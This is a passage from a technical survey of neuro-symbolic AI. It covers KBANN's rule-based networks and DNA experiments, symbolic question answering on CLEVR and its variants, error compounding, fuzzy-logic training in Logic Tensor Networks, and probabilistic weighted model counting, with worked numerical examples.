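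For the rule that A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not, P is 3, so the bias is 10. If B, C and D are 1 and E is 0, the unit receives 12 − 10 = 2, and its output is about 0.88. If D is 0 instead, it receives 8 − 10 = −2, and its output drops to about 0.12. If all four are 1, it receives 12 − 4 − 10 = −2, and its output is again about 0.12. The unit therefore behaves like the rule, except that when one condition fails its output is small rather than zero, which training can build on.

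When a conclusion can be reached in more than one way, KBANN gives each set of conditions its own unit. Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed directly into the unit for Y, any bias low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to switch it on would also let a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 do so. KBANN instead connects the units for the two sets to Y, whose bias of 2 lets either one switch it on.

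At this point the network reproduces the rules. KBANN then adds input units for facts that an expert thinks are relevant but the rules omit. It also connects neighbouring layers completely, giving each new connection a weight of zero. Users can add extra hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs and start with no assigned meaning. KBANN changes every weight by a tiny random amount so that identical units don't all learn the same thing.

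Backpropagation then adjusts the weights using labeled examples. This proved unexpectedly difficult because a network made from rules starts out confident even when it is wrong, and the error measure usual at the time changes the weights only slightly when an output is close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A rule's author can also mark it as a definition, in which case training leaves its weights unchanged.

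Towell and Shavlik developed a separate method for extracting rules from the trained network, published in 1993 as *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. After training, the weights are no longer multiples of 4, but those leading into a unit tend to cluster. The method replaces each weight with its cluster's average, drops clusters too weak to affect the result, and retrains the biases. If four conditions each have a weight of 4 and the bias is 10, any three of them are enough to activate the unit, which becomes the rule "if at least three of these four hold". On the DNA problems used to test KBANN, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks.

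### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. DNA can be treated as a string of the letters A, G, C and T, so the input was already symbolic. As with MYCIN, the tests measured the quality of the rules and the inference, not grounding.

The first problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene where a protein attaches to begin copying the gene. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Michiel Noordewier took 14 rules from the biological literature, under which a promoter must have the right contact regions and the right shape. One way to meet part of the contact condition is to have the letters TATAAT at a particular distance from the start of the gene. The rules were right for half of the 106 sequences but useless as a classifier, because they were so strict that they rejected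 every sequence, including all the promoters.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every sequence. They used every combination of eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights, for a total of 11,660 networks. KBANN made fewer errors than six methods that learn only from examples and two methods devised by biologists. *Refinement of Approximately Correct Domain Theories*, the 1990 paper that first reported the promoter test, listed 4 errors in 106 for KBANN, 8 for an ordinary network, 12 for a biologist's hand-made procedure and 19 for the decision-tree program ID3.

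These counts somewhat understate the errors of all the learning methods, because the 1994 article treats a sequence as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of the eleven orderings. The data set is also so small that a difference of four errors means little by itself. The inventors of another method, PEBLS, had reported only four errors on the same sequences, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result.

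The learning curves are better evidence. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate on unseen sequences was about 20 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary network. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN also did better than other programs that combined rules with examples. With 80 examples, its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, which revises rules directly in symbolic form.

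The second problem, described by Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out pieces of a gene's message before making a protein. Given 60 letters of DNA, the system had to decide whether the middle was the beginning of a removed piece, the end of one, or neither. There were 3,190 examples from primates and 23 rules. The rules alone classified 61% of the sequences correctly, mainly by answering "neither", and recognised only 3% of one kind of junction.

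With 100 or fewer training examples, KBANN made less than half as many errors as an ordinary network. With large amounts of training data, the ordinary network did slightly better, with an error rate of 5.5% against KBANN's 6.4%. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have held the network close to a solution that plentiful data could improve on, or that these rules may have been too sparse to give it many useful intermediate conclusions to start from.

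Towell and Shavlik also tested what the rules contributed. Networks with the same connections as KBANN but random starting weights did no better than ordinary networks. Ordinary networks whose connections favoured the DNA positions mentioned in the rules did better, but not as well as KBANN. The rules therefore helped both by identifying the relevant DNA positions and by supplying useful intermediate conclusions.

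### What KBANN could not do

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, which have no variables and so cannot cover new objects. The burglar alarm program in the opening section has one rule for everybody who hears the alarm. In KBANN, somebody would have to write one copy for Mary and another for John, and the network could draw no conclusion about a person who arrived later. The splice-junction rules for DNA needed 120 separate entries to state that the letter Y stands for "C or T" at each of 60 positions. Towell and Shavlik thought it unlikely that networks would handle variables in the near future.

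Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules at random, retrained the networks, and found that some errors mattered more than others. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even at one for every two real conditions, because training could reduce their weights. Adding random rules also had little effect. Deleting rules did more harm, and KBANN kept its advantage over an ordinary network only while no more than about 10% of the rules were missing, or roughly one rule in the set of 14. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required something to be absent that should have been present, did the most damage. Once 30% of the conditions were reversed, the network did worse than one that had started without any rules. Towell and Shavlik advise including anything that might be useful, but conclude that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

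Missing rules do harm because training can change a network's weights but cannot add units. Backpropagation has to adapt an existing unit to cover the cases the missing rule would have handled. This may change a rule that was correct, so that the unit's name no longer matches its meaning. David Opitz and Jude Shavlik designed TopGen, first published in 1993, to deal with this problem. It looks for the units that contribute most to the network's mistakes, distinguishing units that are on when they should be off from those that are off when they should be on, and tries adding new units there. The additions correspond to changes a person would make to a rule set, such as adding another way to reach a conclusion or an extra condition to prevent a wrong one. TopGen then keeps the expanded networks that do best on examples set aside for testing them. Adding units makes the network larger and the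 search slower, and the new units have no names until somebody interprets them.

In 1999, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha extended the approach to logic programming with a system usually known as CILP. KBANN gives each level of the rules its own layer, while CILP uses one hidden layer, with one unit per rule, and feeds the outputs back in as inputs. In the burglar alarm example, one pass derives the alarm and the next derives Mary's call, so repeated passes carry out forward chaining with all the rules applied in parallel. Garcez and Zaverucha proved that, for a broad class of logic programs, the network settles on the same conclusions as the program, including those that depend on negation as failure. Training can then refine the network, as in KBANN, but the proof covers only the network before training. CILP also cannot handle rules with variables unless someone first writes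 out every case.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in trained networks

KBANN and CILP contain symbolic structure because their designers built it in. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument did not settle whether ordinary training could produce such structure, and researchers have since looked for it inside trained networks.

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky tested Smolensky's scheme. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to store a list of digits and reproduce it. They then approximated each network's internal code for a list as a sum of filler-role products and gave the approximation to the part of the network that writes out the list. The output was usually still correct, so the networks had learned something close to a tensor product representation without being designed to.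 The result did not hold for four models trained on natural sentences. An approximation that ignored word order fitted their codes almost as well as one with elaborate roles.

Language models have to keep track of which object has which property, so that after reading about a green square and a blue circle, they don't answer that the square is blue. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), found that sufficiently large models from two families attach matching vectors to an object and its property, which work like a shared tag. When the researchers altered these vectors inside a model, its answers changed accordingly. The models add the tag to the word's representation, whereas Smolensky's scheme multiplies filler and role. Interference occurs here too, because the models distinguish two tags less reliably when their vectors are closer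 together.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues, goes further and describes a mechanism that works with variables. The researchers gave language models a few short sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "cat, dog, cat" and "sun, pen, sun", followed by the incomplete sequence "cup, hat", which the models had to continue with "cup". They found three stages of processing in the attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its place in the pattern, as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that an A comes next. Heads in the later layers look up which word A stands for in the current sequence and output it. Interventions on these heads supported this account.

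This resembles variable binding, and it arose from training to predict text. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation of a classical system, though nobody designed the symbols and the network's architecture does not guarantee them. The evidence comes from simple patterns over a few words, where the variables are easy to identify. It does not show that a model uses the same mechanism for every task that requires a rule, or that the mechanism works reliably when it does.

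## Fixed programs run on recognised scenes, 2016–2020

KBANN and CILP worked on inputs that were already symbolic, such as strings of DNA letters. By the mid-2010s neural networks recognised objects in images well enough to supply the symbols, and several groups used these networks to build systems for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures.

Their main test was CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes and questions. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (*CLEVR*, 2016) designed it because earlier question sets had biases that let a model answer correctly without reasoning. A scene contains up to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, each metal or rubber, large or small, and in one of eight colours. The set has 100,000 images and 864,968 questions, according to the survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022). Software generated the questions from 90 families of templates,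 so every question comes with the exact steps that answer it. People answer 92.6% of the questions correctly.

### Neural module networks

The questions "What colour is the dog?" and "Where is the dog?" both require finding the dog. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a small network, or module, for each kind of step and connected the modules according to the question's grammar. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heat map of the red regions and another a heat map of the circles. A third module shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth keeps the regions where the two maps overlap, and a fifth answers yes if anything is left. Training adjusts all the modules together using only the final answers.

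The modules passed heat maps to one another instead of symbols, and the module named "above" shifted a map upwards only because of its training. The system also combined its answer with one from a language network that saw only the question, partly because such a network can guess that a bear is brown. This design answered 72.1% of CLEVR questions correctly. A 2017 system from CLEVR's creators used a neural network to write the sequence of modules and reached 96.9%, but it was trained on the correct steps for all 700,000 training questions.

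### NS-VQA: a table, a program and an executor

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the heat maps with symbols and the learned modules with ordinary code. Their system, NS-VQA, has three parts. The scene parser, which is the concept extractor, turns the image into a table with one row per object. For a simple scene, with positions reduced to a single number, the table might look like this:

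| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Green | Rubber | Cylinder | 1.0 |
| 2 | Large | Red | Metal | Cube | 2.5 |
| 3 | Small | Blue | Rubber | Sphere | 4.0 |
| 4 | Small | Yellow | Metal | Cylinder | 5.2 |

The question parser, a network that reads one sequence and writes another, turns the question into a program. "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the large cube?" becomes a chain of operations, which the executor, a collection of Python functions, applies in order:

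1. List all objects: 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. Keep the large ones: 2.
3. Keep the cubes: 2.
4. Check that exactly one object is left.
5. List everything to the left of it: 1.
6. Keep the cylinders: 1.
7. Check again that one object is left, and return its colour: green.

The executor makes no mistakes of its own, and a person can inspect every step. But the scene parser discards any object it detects with a confidence below 0.9 and lists the rest in the table without probabilities, as if they were certain. Later systems carry the probabilities through the inference.

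Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser with concept supervision, using 4,000 images in which the outline and attributes of every object were marked. They first trained the question parser on 270 questions paired with correct programs, three from each family. They then trained it on questions paired only with answers, rewarding it whenever its program produced the right answer. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90.

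After it was trained on 500 programs, 88% of the programs it wrote matched the intended steps. The 2017 module network recovered only about half of the intended programs after training on 9,000, and tended to write long, wrong programs that happened to give the correct answer.

### Learning concepts from questions and answers

NS-VQA learns to recognise objects from labelled examples. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) dropped both the attribute labels and the example programs. Its system learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and answers about whole images.

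A network describes each object as a list of numbers, and further networks, one for each attribute, convert this list into a vector for the object's colour, shape and so on. Every concept also has a vector. The closer the object's colour vector is to the vector for "red", the higher the probability that the object is red. The executor then works on these probabilities. Suppose that two objects have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being red, and 0.8 and 0.9 of being cubes. The operation that keeps red cubes takes the smaller number for each object, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. "Is there a red cube?" returns the larger of these, 0.8, and "How many red cubes are there?" returns their sum, 1.0. (Taking the smaller number differs from weighted model counting, which would multiply the probabilities of independent symbols.)

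If the correct count is 2, training can trace the error back through the sum to the vectors and adjust them. It cannot do this for the choice of program, because that choice is discrete. The system therefore searches for programs that give the right answer and learns from those. Some are right by accident, since the red object left of the sphere may also be the red object left of the cube in one scene. The wrong program will fail on some other scene, so with enough scenes it has less influence on training.

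Mao and colleagues first trained their system on short questions about scenes of three objects, then gradually added relations, longer questions and more objects. When they started with crowded scenes instead, the system never did better than guessing.

| System | Programs used in training | Labels for objects | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 module network | 700,000 | None | 96.9% |
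| MAC, an end-to-end network | None | None | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | 270 | Outlines and attributes in 4,000 images | 99.8% |
| Concept Learner | None | Boxes around objects in 4,000 images | 98.9% |

MAC's score shows that CLEVR does not require symbols, given enough data. The hybrid Concept Learner needed less data. Trained on a tenth of the images, it still scored 98.9%, while MAC fell to 67.3%. But besides the boxes, the Concept Learner relied on a vision network already trained on a large collection of labeled photographs, a hand-written list of the words that name concepts, and all the executor's operations.

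### Tests on new combinations

A variant of CLEVR called CoGenT tests whether a system can recognise familiar shapes in unfamiliar colours. In the training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swap the two sets of colours.

NS-VQA scored 99.8% on the training combinations of shape and colour but only 63.9% on the swapped ones, worse than several ordinary networks that scored between 73% and 79%. Its scene parser had learned to tell shapes by their colours, so it classified a red cube as a cylinder, and the executor applied its rules correctly to the wrong table. When Yi and colleagues used a separate network to identify shapes from a greyscale image, accuracy on the swapped combinations rose to 98.4% with the same rules. The Concept Learner scored 98.9% on the swapped combinations, but its attribute networks had been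 pretrained and stayed fixed during the test. Mao and colleagues found that learning the concepts directly on the restricted images led to the same confusion of shape with colour.

The Concept Learner generalised better than its competitors to larger scenes and longer questions. After training on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size, against 91.9% for the best competitor. This mainly tested recognition and execution, because the question parser had already seen questions of every length.

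*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested NS-VQA's question parser. CLEVR contains questions about objects of the same size as another object, and questions that join two descriptions with "and" or "or", but never a "same size" description inside an "and" or "or". The seven CLOSURE tests use combinations like this that CLEVR lacks. NS-VQA scored between 95% and 98% on four of the tests, but 33%, 50% and 70% on the three that involved "and" or "or", with large differences between training runs. The executor had every operation it needed, but the parser wrote the wrong programs. After training on 36 more examples of each kind, with their programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests.

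The 2017 module network scored only 45% to 65% on the same three tests, even when Bahdanau and colleagues gave it the correct programs. Its modules had learned to work in the arrangements that occurred in training and failed when connected differently. A hand-written function for "or" works in any arrangement, but a neural parser must call it at the right point. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about systematicity therefore applies separately to each neural part of a hybrid.

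### CLEVRER: questions about video

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to moving objects, with 20,000 five-second videos of simulated collisions on a tabletop. Its questions are of four types: what a video shows, what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened without a particular object. The paper's hybrid system, NS-DR, adds a neural network that predicts how objects move and collide to the three parts of NS-VQA. To answer a "what if" question, NS-DR predicts the motion again without the object, and the executor runs its program on the result.

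Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The other types offer several options, and the system must judge each one. The per-option score is the share of options judged correctly, and random guessing gets about 50% on this measure. The per-question score is the share of questions for which the system judges every option correctly.

| Question type | NS-DR, per option | NS-DR, per question | Best other system, per question |
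|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 87.6% | 79.6% | 23.7% |
| Predictive | 82.9% | 68.7% | 48.9% |
| Counterfactual | 74.1% | 42.2% | 25.1% |

On descriptive questions, NS-DR scored 88.1%, only slightly better than the best end-to-end network at 86.4%. Its main advantage was on questions about causes, where it could use an explicit list of objects and collisions. Yi, Gan and colleagues attribute its low counterfactual score to the motion predictor, which becomes less accurate over longer periods. They call NS-DR an oracle model, and it needed object outlines and attributes for 4,000 video frames as well as 1,000 example programs.

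### How errors accumulate

NS-DR's two scores on CLEVRER's predictive questions show how errors compound. Each question has two options, and NS-DR judged 82.9% of options correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get both options right 0.829 × 0.829 = 68.7% of the time, which matches its per-question score. In general, if an answer requires n symbols to be right, and each is right independently with probability p, the answer is right with probability pⁿ.

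| Accuracy per symbol | 10 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

Accuracy declines in the same way on the longer digit sums in the opening section. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) reports that a system that read 98.5% of digits correctly had an accuracy of roughly 0.985 to the power of 2N on sums of two N-digit numbers. Researchers now use this formula as a benchmark for the best result that a given digit reader allows. *Casper* (2026) assumes a reader that is right 99.5% of the time, for which the formula gives 27.7% on 256 digits and 0.6% on 1,024.

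The formula underestimates accuracy when the answer doesn't depend on every symbol. The Concept Learner classified each property of an object correctly about 99% of the time. Ten objects with four properties each make 40 symbols, for which the formula gives 67%. Yet the system answered 98.9% of the questions correctly, because a typical question involves only a few of the 40. A rule may also need only one of several symbols. If a scene has three red objects and the system recognises each with probability 0.9, it recognises all three 73% of the time but at least one 99.9% of the time, and one is enough to answer "Is there anything red?"

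Errors can also cancel. A system that reads a 3 as a 4 and a 6 as a 5 still gets the sum of 9. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) reports that networks trained on sums of two digits got the sum right significantly more often than the digits. Errors may also cluster in the same questions, so that fewer questions are wrong. Even with only two options per question and independent errors, NS-DR's 87.6% accuracy per option on explanatory questions would give 76.7% per question. Its actual score per question is higher, possibly because missing one collision affects several options at once.

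The formula overestimates accuracy when p is measured on easier scenes than those the system will be used on. Adding objects to a scene adds symbols, but the objects also hide one another, so p falls as n rises. If accuracy per symbol is 99% in sparse scenes and 95% in crowded ones, using the sparse figure for ten symbols in a crowded scene gives 90%, when the true value is 60%. Yi, Wu and colleagues tested NS-VQA on Minecraft scenes, where most of its wrong answers came from heavily hidden objects. The formula also ignores objects that the detector misses and questions that the parser misreads.

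### Why the systems did not carry over to natural images

NS-VQA's object detector has 48 classes, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colours. It either gives an orange cone one of these labels or leaves it out of the table. CLEVR's scenes also avoid most of the difficulties of photographs, which *VQA and Visual Reasoning* lists as lighting, the diversity of objects and ambiguity. *Super-CLEVR* (2022) replaces the simple shapes with vehicles, and every system tested lost accuracy. A version of NS-VQA that kept its probabilities scored about three percentage points higher than the original.

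The Concept Learner's vocabulary is easier to extend. When Mao and colleagues tried the model on photographs, it did about as well as two ordinary networks. GQA, a set of 22 million questions about real images, is a harder test (Hudson and Manning, 2019, *GQA*). Strong models of the time scored 54.1% on it, and people scored 89.3%. Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Concepts and Operations*, rebuilt the Concept Learner for GQA and got 47.0%, compared with 98.9% on CLEVR.

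Li and colleagues point to two differences in the data. CLEVR has 19 concepts that occur equally often, while GQA has thousands, most of them rare. The steps of a real question also differ in importance. When asked whether there is a bag that is not black, the system answered yes because its confidence in finding a black bag outweighed the "not black" step. Letting the system learn a weight for each concept and each step raised accuracy to 56.1%, still below the 60% to 63% reached by the best end-to-end networks.

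The same system scored 89.6%, as high as people do, when it used correct scene descriptions written by people instead of the recognised scenes. Recognition was therefore the main obstacle on GQA. A better question parser raised the share of exactly correct programs from 85% to 91% but improved answer accuracy by only 0.1 points.

This result overstates how much the operations can cover, because GQA's questions, like CLEVR's, were generated from programs. People ask questions that no operation covers. One set of human-written questions about CLEVR scenes includes "Are all the balls small?", but CLEVR's programs have no operation for "all". NS-VQA scored about 67% on this set, whether it had learned from 500 example programs or 18,000. More examples can teach the parser to use the existing operations but cannot add new ones. Each new domain needed more hand-written code. Mao and colleagues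 added two operations for Minecraft, one to find the closest or farthest object and one to check whether an object belongs to a group, and Li and colleagues had to add others before the Concept Learner could run on GQA.

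## Inference rules turned into differentiable functions, 2016–2026

NS-VQA's executor worked on a finished table of objects, so a wrong answer could not be used to train the scene parser. The Concept Learner avoided this problem by passing probabilities through its operations, but those operations were specific to scenes. From 2016 onwards, several groups built more general systems that pass probabilities through logical rules written by the user.

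### Why rules need a learning signal

Backpropagation adjusts a network by following the gradient, which gives how much a slight increase in each of the network's outputs would change the error. A function is differentiable if it has a gradient, and ordinary inference on discrete symbols has no useful gradient.

Suppose a digit classifier gives each of two images a probability of 0.4 of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. The label is the sum of the digits, 4, but an inference layer that accepts only the most likely digit for each image computes 1 + 1 = 2. Raising the probability of a 3 in the first image from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change this answer, and neither does any other small adjustment. The answer changes only when another digit becomes more likely than 1, and then it jumps, so it gives no information about which way to adjust the probabilities during training.

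*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) points out that a neural network loses differentiability when combined with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula.

Researchers have replaced hard inference rules with two kinds of differentiable function. Fuzzy logic computes how true a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1, and probabilistic logic computes the probability that it is true. The two often give the same result for simple statements, but they produce different gradients during training and need very different amounts of computation.

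### Degrees of truth in Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) proposed Real Logic, a language in which statements have truth values from 0 to 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) gave a fuller account under the same main title. Real Logic represents an object as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. A predicate is a function, often a neural network, that takes the numbers for one or more objects and returns a truth value. Badreddine and colleagues describe this value as the system's degree of confidence that the statement is true.

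A variable stands for a batch of examples. With three people and two towns, "x lives in y" produces a grid of six truth values, one for each pair. The same network evaluates any person, so the rules also apply to people not in the training data. KBANN and CILP could not do this, because someone had to write out every case in advance.

The system combines truth values with arithmetic. One common choice is product logic, shown here for a statement A with truth value a = 0.7 and a statement B with b = 0.4:

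| Statement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − a | 0.30 |
| A and B | a × b | 0.28 |
| A or B | a + b − a × b | 0.82 |
| If A, then B | 1 − a + a × b | 0.58 |

These formulas agree with ordinary logic when a and b are exactly 0 or 1. Between those values they change smoothly, so they have gradients.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, show how such a rule can teach a network about an unlabelled picture. The picture contains two objects. The network's confidence is 0.9 that one of them is a chair and 0.95 that the other is part of it. For the part, it gives 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". The rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest.

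The premise has the value 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the conclusion 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the rule's truth value for this pair is 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55, or about 0.615. Including the other pairings of the two objects lowers it to 0.612. Training adjusts the network to raise this value. The gradient is largest for "cushion", at about 0.77 against 0.43 for "armrest", so the network becomes more confident that the part is a cushion, although nobody labelled it.

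### Equivalent formulas with different scores

In ordinary logic, "A and A" is equivalent to "A". In product logic, if A has the value 0.7, "A and A" has the value 0.49. Two other well-known sets of operators avoid some anomalies of this kind but not others. Gödel logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Łukasiewicz logic uses a + b − 1 for "and", with a floor of 0, and a + b for "or", with a ceiling of 1.

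| With A at 0.7 | Expected from ordinary logic | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.70, the same as A | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A or not A | 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1 |
| A and not A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0 |

The result therefore depends on how the rule is phrased, and this also affects training. For example, "A or not A" is always true, so it contains no information about A. Yet its product value is 1 − a + a², which rises as a moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A network trained on this statement would become more confident about A without any evidence.

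The choice of operator also determines how much gradient reaches the network. A rule about all objects combines their truth values into one value for the batch. In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient of this combined value is zero unless nearly all the truth values are close to 1. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that for n values it is nonzero for only 1 in n! of the possible combinations, or about 1 in 3.6 million for ten values. Taking the minimum always gives a gradient, but only for the lowest value, which may belong to a genuine exception to the rule. They recommend summing the logarithms of the values, which gives the logarithm of their product and provides a gradient for every case.

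### Which half of a rule the gradient changes

When a network's outputs violate an if-then rule, training can raise the conclusion's value or lower the premise's value. In product logic, the gradient for the conclusion equals the premise's value, and the gradient for the premise equals the conclusion's value minus one. Consider the rule that all ravens are black and an object that the network rates 0.9 for "raven" and 0.1 for "black". The gradient pushes "black" up with a strength of 0.9 and "raven" down with the same strength.

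When a network labels an object a raven but not black, the rule that ravens are black cannot determine which labels, if any, are wrong. The object might be a black raven in poor light, something other than a raven, or one of the rare white ravens, or the network could be wrong about both labels. Van Krieken and colleagues note that most things that are not black are not ravens, so lowering the network's confidence in "raven" is usually the right correction.

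Training on the rule that ravens are black can raise the score for "black" and lower the score for "raven" at the same time, with odd results. If the network starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", training on the rule alone could end at 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". These scores satisfy the rule completely, but the network now gives "black" the maximum score because the object looked like a raven, and no longer classifies it as a raven.

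Most objects in a typical data set are neither ravens nor black, so both values are near 0. For these objects, the gradient on "black" is close to zero, while the gradient on "raven" is close to its maximum. Much of the signal therefore goes into lowering "raven" values that are already low.

van Krieken and colleagues tested these effects on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules for the rest included "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". A network trained only on the labelled images reached 95.2%. With product operators throughout, the rules raised this to 96.5%. The Gödel version of "if-then" never changes the premise, and when the researchers used it with operators that otherwise worked well, accuracy fell to 90.5%. Only 5% of its gradient went towards conclusions that were actually true.

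The best result was 98.0%, from a combination of operators that no longer obeys the usual laws of logic. Ladder Networks had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images and no logical rules. The experiment is evidence that rules can make up for missing labels, but on this task they were less effective than Ladder Networks.

A high truth value after training does not prove a statement. A statement follows from a set of rules only if it holds in every situation in which the rules hold, and a trained network represents just one such situation. Badreddine and colleagues therefore test a conclusion by refutation, looking for a way to satisfy the rules while making the conclusion false. They give an example in which this captures logical consequence better than reading the conclusion's truth value from the trained network.

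### Does grounding lead to compositionality?

*Grounding vs. Compositionality* uses Logic Tensor Networks to test the common assumption that a system that recognises symbols correctly can also reason with them in new combinations. The test problems are images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. A standard Logic Tensor Network has to go from the image to the complete solution in one pass, while the paper's new system, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN), works in steps.

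The iLTN keeps a table of probabilities for the digit in each cell. At each step it measures how far the table violates the rules and reduces the violation by gradient descent on the probabilities. It then moves the table towards a definite choice of digits and repeats, until a small network determines that it should stop. Training compares the table with the correct solution after every step.

Both systems recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on. They then faced three kinds of new puzzle:

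| What was new in the test | One-pass network | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 4 of 50 puzzles | 31 of 50 puzzles |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on "all different" only | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need long deductions | 4% | 36% |

Neither system could name the new digits, but the iLTN's internal representations of a 7 and an 8 still differed, which is enough to apply the rule that all digits in a row must differ.

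The paper concludes that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for compositionality. The evidence that it is not sufficient is reasonable but less direct than it looks, because the one-pass network differed from the iLTN in both its architecture and the feedback it received. The results show that learning to deduce step by step helps on these puzzles, but correct symbols can still be sufficient for a system whose rules are fixed in advance, since an ordinary Sudoku solver needs no training once it has the right digits.

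The evidence that grounding is necessary comes from a version of the iLTN that received the correct symbols directly and trained only on reasoning. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the constraints, against 0.76 for the full system, and solved eight fewer puzzles on average. The paper suggests that learning from noisy images made the full system more robust. But because the weaker version already had perfect symbols, the result supports joint training and provides little evidence that grounding is necessary. All the puzzles were synthetic, with simple images.

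### Adding up the assignments that satisfy a rule

Probabilistic systems ask how likely it is that the symbols, taken together, satisfy the rule, and they answer with the weighted model counting of the opening section. If the network's predictions for different symbols are independent, the probability of each assignment is a product. Two different assignments cannot both be the case, so these products can be added:

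P(answer) = Σ p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₘ(xₘ)

Here pₖ(xₖ) is the probability that the network gives to value xₖ for symbol k, and the sum covers every assignment from which the rules derive the answer. The model's designer chooses whether to assume independence, and Marra and colleagues list several systems that do not assume it.

For the two images with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the digits 1, 2 and 3, the sums have these probabilities:

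| Sum | Pairs of digits | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (1, 2), (2, 1) | 0.24 |
| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 0.33 |
| 5 | (2, 3), (3, 2) | 0.18 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 0.09 |

Choosing the most likely digits, (1, 1), gives 2, which has a probability of only 0.16. Summing the probabilities of all the pairs that produce each answer makes 4 the most likely, at 0.33, because three pairs add up to 4, though each is less likely than (1, 1).

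The sum also provides the missing learning signal. If the correct label is 4, training adjusts the network to increase the probability of 4, currently 0.33. The pair (1, 3) contributes 0.12 of this, (2, 2) contributes 0.09 and (3, 1) contributes 0.12. Given the label, the first image is a 1 with probability 0.12 / 0.33 = 0.36, a 2 with probability 0.27 and a 3 with probability 0.36. The network had assigned 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The gradient on its raw scores equals the probabilities given the label minus the network's original ones, so training raises the score for 3 slightly and lowers the other two.

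Some sums are more informative training labels than others. If the digit classifier starts with equal probabilities for 0 to 9, a sum of 9 leaves all ten digits equally likely for each image, so the gradient is zero. A sum of 0 means both images are 0, and a sum of 18 means both are 9. The classifier can learn 0 and 9 from these cases, then use them to work out other digits.

Summing the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy a formula gives equivalent formulas the same value, because the same assignments satisfy them. Fuzzy logic doesn't guarantee this. If A has probability 0.7, the sum gives "A and A" probability 0.7 and "A or not A" probability 1. Product logic gives the same results as the sum as long as no symbol occurs more than once in a formula. But fuzzy logic needs only one pass through the formula, however many symbols it contains, while the sum may have a very large number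 of terms.

### Training penalties and rules kept at test time

The semantic loss turns this sum into a penalty. A designer writes a constraint on the network's outputs, the system computes the probability that the constraint holds, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.

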